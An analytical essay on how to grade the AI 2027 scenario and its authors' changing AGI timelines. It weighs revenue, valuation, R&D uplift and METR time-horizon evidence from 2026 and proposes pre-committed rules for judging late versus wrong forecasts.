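Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about two and a half years away in January 2025 and almost five years away a year later. A forecaster who postpones a disaster each time it gets close can never be proved wrong, and his record in 2025 looked like that. By then the AI 2027 team had also replaced its headline milestone with a weaker one, and in August 2026 it excluded deliberate slowdowns from its forecasts.

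The April update, which opens with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", argues that forecasts should move both earlier and later as evidence comes in. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier forecasts support this. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Both medians moved decades earlier, then a few years later in 2025. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was only a little over two years away.

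It is a good sign when forecasters move their dates both earlier and later, but it doesn't show that each move was the right size. A forecaster who can already tell that new evidence will probably make her date earlier should move it now. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information that pointed towards shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his own once he knew more, but he kept the model's median. He shortened his timelines in April, and could probably have made part of that change in December.

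He also moved his date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that he was adjusting too slowly.

Kokotajlo had said in December that he would shorten his timelines if horizon growth continued at its current pace or faster, though he thought it would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He would also take revenue growth of four times or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of two times or less as evidence for longer ones. Horizon growth stayed fast, and he moved his dates earlier. This is good evidence against the charge, although he hadn't said how far he would move them, and he hadn't listed a lower requirement for AC as a reason to move them.

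The charge is stronger against the milestone. One reader objected that AC is defined by a choice no company really faces, between its human software engineers and its AI, and that even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether AC had arrived. An author accepted the weakness but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. Outsiders could check that more easily, though high spending wouldn't show that the company could do without its engineers. Until the project adds a test like that, its dates for AC will be hard to prove wrong.

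### How to report a change of date

One reader commented under the project's clarification that it would be more interesting to hear which facts or ideas the authors had changed their minds about than to hear the new dates. Lifland replied "Fair enough" and pointed to the reasons he and Kokotajlo had already given. The reader's request suggests that anyone who changes a date should name the observation that caused the change and say how far it would have moved the date with the rest of the model unchanged.

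The December post comes closest to passing this test, because it separates the 0.6 years from the changes to the model. Kokotajlo's August 2025 revision fails, because his short public explanation was that he had talked to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and broadly agreed with him. Greenblatt's own 2026 revision does better, because the title of the Redwood Research post names the observation that AIs can often do very large programming tasks if the results are easy to check. He raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, while warning that his guesses were unstable. That moves the odds from about 0.18 to 0.43, so the evidence would have to be about 2.4 times as likely if full automation arrives by then as if it doesn't.

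A forecaster can do the same calculation for an event that hasn't happened. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave AGI a 23% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2028, or about 2.6 percentage points for each month in between. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first 23% is ruled out, and his new median would be the date by which half of the remaining 77% has accumulated, which is the 61.5% point of the old forecast. At the same monthly rate, that date is around April 2029, or somewhat later if the monthly probability falls after 2028. The absence of AGI in 2027 would therefore justify moving his median by about five months, and he would need other evidence to move it by a year.

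## Setting in advance what would count as late and what as wrong

A judge can describe almost any failed prediction as a late one. If no superhuman coder exists in March 2027, the judge can say that events are moving more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, and if none exists in 2035, that they are moving more slowly still. The AI Futures Project's grading method doesn't prevent this, because it sets no minimum pace for the story to count as on track.

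### The "off on timing" defence

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock catalogued the ways experts defended failed forecasts. Some blamed an unforeseeable shock. Others said they were wrong only about the timing and the event was still coming. Tetlock found that experts used such defences mostly after failures, and that those who had been right rarely credited lucky timing.

The defence that a prediction was only late is sometimes true. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. For Anthropic's own code, the prediction came true up to a year late.

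That doesn't vindicate the prediction as listeners understood it. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of their code. Forecasters can be excused for an event arriving late only if the consequences they expected from it also follow.

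Late events are easier to tell from a wrong story if the forecaster gave a range beforehand, as the AI 2027 team did. Its members' median forecasts for a superhuman coder fell between 2028 and 2030. The cause of a delay matters too, since a chip shortage, for example, would leave the story's mechanism intact.

The most useful check is whether the new date stays the same when it is recalculated later. If events keep unfolding at 0.75 of the predicted pace, a proportional stretch puts superintelligence in December 2028, whether the judge does the calculation in 2026 or 2027. If progress had instead stopped in August 2026, with 12 months of the story covered, the stretched date would be January 2030 when calculated at the end of 2026 and October 2032 when calculated a year later. When the date slips by more than a month each month, the event is getting further away. So far the stretched date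 has moved earlier, from mid-2029 in February's grading to December 2028 in August's.

### A late hit is still a miss

The State of AI Report (2026) counts a forecast as a miss if it has not come true by its deadline, even if it comes true later, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody was known to have done so by the deadline, so it recorded a miss and did not revise it when events caught up with the prediction. A 2018 forecast about the role of Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms in the US–China trade war also failed in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

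They never edit a prediction's wording after publication or revise a verdict without saying so. They say timing is their most common kind of error, ahead of direction. In a July 2026 analysis, their forecasts about companies and products scored 75%, counting partial hits as half, and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%. The geopolitics and investment groups have only four forecasts each, so this is weak evidence that politics and deals are harder to date than technology.

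The rule suits forecasts with a one-year deadline. *AI 2027* has dated chapters, but its authors thought those dates were more likely to be too early than too late. A judge can account for both facts by making two entries for each claim, one for whether it came true on time and one for when it came true, if it ever did. The second entry should never change the first.

### Four tests for the end of 2026

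In its February grading, the AI Futures Project listed the values that the story implies for the end of 2026. The table compares them with the latest values as of early December.

| Measure | Story, end of 2026 | Latest value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | About $81 billion (Anthropic, 31 October) | Passed about six months early |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | $1.63 trillion, or about $2.2 trillion with employees' stock (Anthropic, 3 December) | Up to three months behind |
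| AI R&D uplift | 1.9x | Roughly 2.4x (Anthropic, October) | Probably passed, on weak evidence |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks, or about a year | Beyond what METR's May tasks could measure | Open |

Revenue is the clearest result. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the annual run rate at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. Anthropic took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, or $46 billion and $68 billion at annual rates. If growth was steady between the middles of those quarters, annualized revenue passed $55 billion in late June. The story puts that level 21 months after publication, and Anthropic reached it in about 15, so it moved about 1.4 times as fast as the story.

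The answer is less clear for a judge who chose OpenAI in April 2025 and stayed with it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. Very fast growth in September could explain part of the gap, but the two figures probably count different things. OpenAI has passed the test by the first figure but is well short by the second.

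The valuation depends on which shares the judge counts. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a market value of $1.63 trillion at $122.18 a share. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* also counts employees' options and restricted shares, giving a value of $1.75 trillion at $97.17 a share. On that basis, $122.18 a share implies about $2.2 trillion. If the story's valuation grows steadily from $1 trillion at the end of April, Anthropic's pace on 3 December was 0.86 by the narrower count and 0.99 by the wider one.

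To reach $2.5 trillion by New Year's Eve, Anthropic's shares would have to trade at about $139 on the wider share count or $187 on the narrower. The price touched $73.85 on 25 November, which was $1.3 trillion on the wider count, and was two-thirds higher eight days later, so a judge should use the average price for December. The judge should also choose the share count now and decide whether SpaceX, which merged with xAI and was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, counts as an AI company. OpenAI doesn't affect the result, because Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) puts it at half the target.

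### What 1.9x uplift would look like

The judge has to infer AI R&D uplift from the overall speed of progress. Under the scenario's rule for combining algorithms and computing power, a 1.9x uplift makes total progress 1.45 times as fast. METR credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up it found at Anthropic. If AI's share is the same, total progress must be at least 1.56 times as fast to meet the test (0.45 ÷ 0.8, plus 1).

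Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 1.56 is near the bottom of that interval, so the speedup probably passes the test, unless the index is misleading.

METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look impressive. Staff told METR that AI still mostly assists research at Anthropic and does little fully autonomous work. In informal Slack polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

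Other forecasters had predicted lower numbers. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR repeats its study with the same index and gets a similar result, the scenario deserves credit for this row. If the next figure falls below 1.56, the judge should reassess the row.

### Why the time horizon is so hard to read

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its success falls to 50% is outside the range of the data, and small changes in the fit shift it a lot. That's why, in May, METR called its readings above 16 hours unreliable.

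The AI 2027 team uses the 80% horizon instead. In late 2025, Redwood Research extrapolated METR's trend and expected horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. If the ratio between those two figures is about right, METR's May tasks became unreliable for measurement at an 80% horizon of roughly three hours. Reaching three working weeks, or 120 hours, would take more than five doublings from there, and reaching a working year would take more than nine.

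METR has since extended the test with new tasks, many of which it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). If a task that METR estimates at 120 hours really takes 60, the measured time horizon is one doubling too long, equivalent to about four months of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

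Some of the new tasks also need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so a three-week horizon on easily checked coding tasks would be weaker support for the scenario than it seems.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises smoothly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The original timelines model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, within that range, so an AI system could have made the first doubling with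 very little real improvement.

The horizon is still useful despite these problems. A judge can say now that a horizon of less than three working weeks at the end of December would be behind schedule on both of the project's lines, and one of more than a year would be ahead on both. Anything in between should be left open, because the two lines are four doublings apart.

### Passing all four tests wouldn't settle 2027

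The AI Futures Project warned in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. The reasoning is sound, though the warning could also be an excuse prepared early. Revenue and valuation reflect what customers and investors think, and a time horizon measures what AI can do on tasks people have already specified. But a takeoff requires AI to do research without people.

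Redwood Research said that even if AIs were speeding up research engineers about threefold by June 2026 and usually completing tasks that take weeks, it would put the chance of full automation of AI research before May 2027 at only about 20%.

### Redwood's milestones for AGI by early 2027

That 20% comes from an exercise that judges of AI 2027 could copy. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", which can match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, but it didn't say what should happen before then. Redwood, which thought the prediction only 6% likely to come true, derived the intermediate steps from AI 2027.

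Redwood placed powerful AI in September 2027 of the scenario, halfway between two of its later milestones. It judged that real AI in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025 level, 27 months before that point. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, the same progress had to happen in 17 months, or about 60% of the time. The gap between the superhuman coder and powerful AI therefore shrinks from six months to three and a half. Redwood then filled in the earlier steps by hand, assuming that progress would speed up along the way.

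| Date | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speed up research engineers 1.8x; usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Speed them up almost 3x; usually complete two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Speed them up about 5x; usually complete tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Automate research engineering fully, or nearly so |
| February 2027 | Automate all AI research and development |
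| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Redwood expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row, with a speed-up of about 1.75x. If it did, Redwood wrote, Anthropic should regard its view as dramatically falsified and say so, while Redwood would move its own dates slightly later. Redwood set the start of July 2027 as the final deadline for Anthropic's prediction, because "early 2027" could charitably mean the first half of the year. If AIs plainly can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by then, the prediction has failed.

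The record so far falls between the two columns of expectations. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was already 2x, higher than Redwood had expected for December, though coding is only part of research engineering. But METR's finding that Anthropic's research mostly isn't autonomous suggests the December 2026 milestone won't be met. Redwood also underestimated revenue. It expected AI companies to have about $100 billion in annualised revenue by the start of May 2027, but Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed that by the end of October 2026, even on the lower figure for OpenAI.

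Redwood can plan to move its dates later in the most likely case without having to move them now, as long as the less likely outcomes would move them earlier by a much larger amount. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance. She has an 80% chance of seeing evidence that lowers her forecast to 15%, and a 20% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 40%. Her expected forecast is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%, the same as her current one.

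The exercise's one serious weakness is that Redwood wrote the milestones for Anthropic, so Anthropic can say it never agreed to them. The AI 2027 team can't say that about the milestones in AI 2027, because it set them itself.

The same arithmetic shows when the scenario's original dates are out of reach. By August 2026, events had covered 12 of the 33 months between publication and December 2027. Covering the other 21 in the 17 months left would take 1.24 times the scenario's pace. If events continue at 0.75 times that pace, the required pace rises to 1.44 at the end of 2026 and about 2.1 by the end of June 2027. By then, reaching superintelligence in December would require progress twice as fast as in a story where AI is already speeding up research tenfold.

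### A scorecard that says what would change its verdicts

The *Situational Awareness* (2026) scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts covers eight predictions. As of June 2026, it has three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Its author, who says that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text, also set out the evidence that would change the grades:

- The claim that models outperform college graduates becomes wrong if, by the end of 2026, they can't finish most entry-level office tasks without a person cleaning up afterwards.
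- The claim that AI keeps improving with scale becomes wrong if the next generation of models falls more than a factor of ten below the trend line, or if a major company abandons the idea.
- The claim that open-source models will fade, now marked wrong, becomes open again if those models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations.
- AGI by 2027 becomes wrong on 1 January 2028 if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering.

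The scorecard is fairer than most because its verdicts can improve as well as worsen. Its condition on scaling is easy to check if someone names the trend line. The other conditions need more work because nobody has chosen the office tasks, and the author left "meaningful fraction" to be defined before the deadline.

Automation needs to be defined before the result is known, because afterward each side will find its own definition obvious. Anthropic reported that AI accounted for over 90% of its code by September 2026. The prediction would already be right if automation is measured by share of code, but it's still far from right if the test is whether the company could do without its engineers.

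### A sample set of rules for *AI 2027*

The rules below are one way to commit in advance. Other judges may use different numbers, as long as they choose them before seeing the results.

1. Every dated claim gets a verdict on its due date, under both the strict and the charitable reading. If the event happens later, the judge records the date but leaves the verdict alone.
2. Every six months from 31 December 2026, the judge measures the pace of capability and research speed-up, using the same list each time. A pace of 0.9 or more is on time, and 0.5 to 0.9 is late. Below 0.5 at two gradings in a row, the scenario is wrong on time.
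3. The mechanism is wrong if AI R&D uplift is still below 4x a year after the Automated Coder arrives. It's also wrong if uplift reaches 10x while the leading company still couldn't do without its human software engineers, or if uplift stays above 4x for a year and total progress is less than 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI.
4. If there is no Automated Coder by 31 March 2029, the scenario is wrong, and "slower" is no longer an answer.
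5. The clock stops only when a government or the leading company publicly halts frontier training, and for no more than six months in total.

A threshold of 0.5 is low enough that changing the averaging method shouldn't trigger it, because the various ways of averaging the 2025 predictions gave paces from 0.58 to 0.84. At August's pace of 0.75, the scenario is late.

The date in rule 4 comes from the same threshold. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives about 24 months after publication, so at half speed it would arrive after 48 months, in the spring of 2029. Using the slightly weaker Automated Coder gives the scenario a little extra room. Kokotajlo should be comfortable with this deadline, since his August forecast for the harder milestone of AGI implies roughly a 60% chance by then. Lifland might not be, because in April 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030. By that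 forecast, the scenario he helped write would more likely than not fail. That is acceptable because the rule is meant to test the published story, not its authors' personal medians.

Rule 3 concerns only the order that the plot depends on. In the story, AI R&D uplift is 4x when the coder arrives and 10x three months later, so allowing a year for it just to stay at 4x is generous. An uplift of 4x should also make total progress 2.5 times as fast, well above 1.5. Political events can lower the scenario's order score without affecting this mechanism, so China's failure to nationalise AI research is judged under rule 1 instead.

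Rule 5 will probably cause the most argument. The AI 2027 team now forecasts what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down, so without a cap, every pause could be used to extend the deadline. Six months is an arbitrary limit, but a much longer halt would mean governments or companies had chosen a future the main story doesn't describe. In that case the judge should record that the no-slowdown condition wasn't met and stop grading the scenario's speed.
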